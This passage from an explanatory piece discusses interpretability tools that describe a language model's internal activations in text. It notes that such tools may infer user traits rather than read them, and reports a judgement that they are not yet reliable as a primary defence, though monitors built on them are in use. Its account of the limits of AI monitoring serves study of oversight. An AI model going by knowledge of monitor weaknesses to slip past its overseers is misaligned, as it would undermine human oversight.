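The question of direct access or inference also applies to the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions mention traits of the user, such as their occupation, that a reader could work out from the conversation. If the activations contain information about hospital wards and night shifts, and the description says the user is a nurse, the model may already have drawn that conclusion, or the tool may have inferred it from the same information.

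In December 2026, Lindsey judged that turning a model's internal activity into text was proving practical, but that the tools for doing so were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The experiment with invented people could test a tool as well as a model. If the tool reported that the model knew the birthplaces of people with familiar names, including those whose birthplaces had never appeared in training, it would be responding to familiarity rather than knowledge, or repeating the model's mistake.
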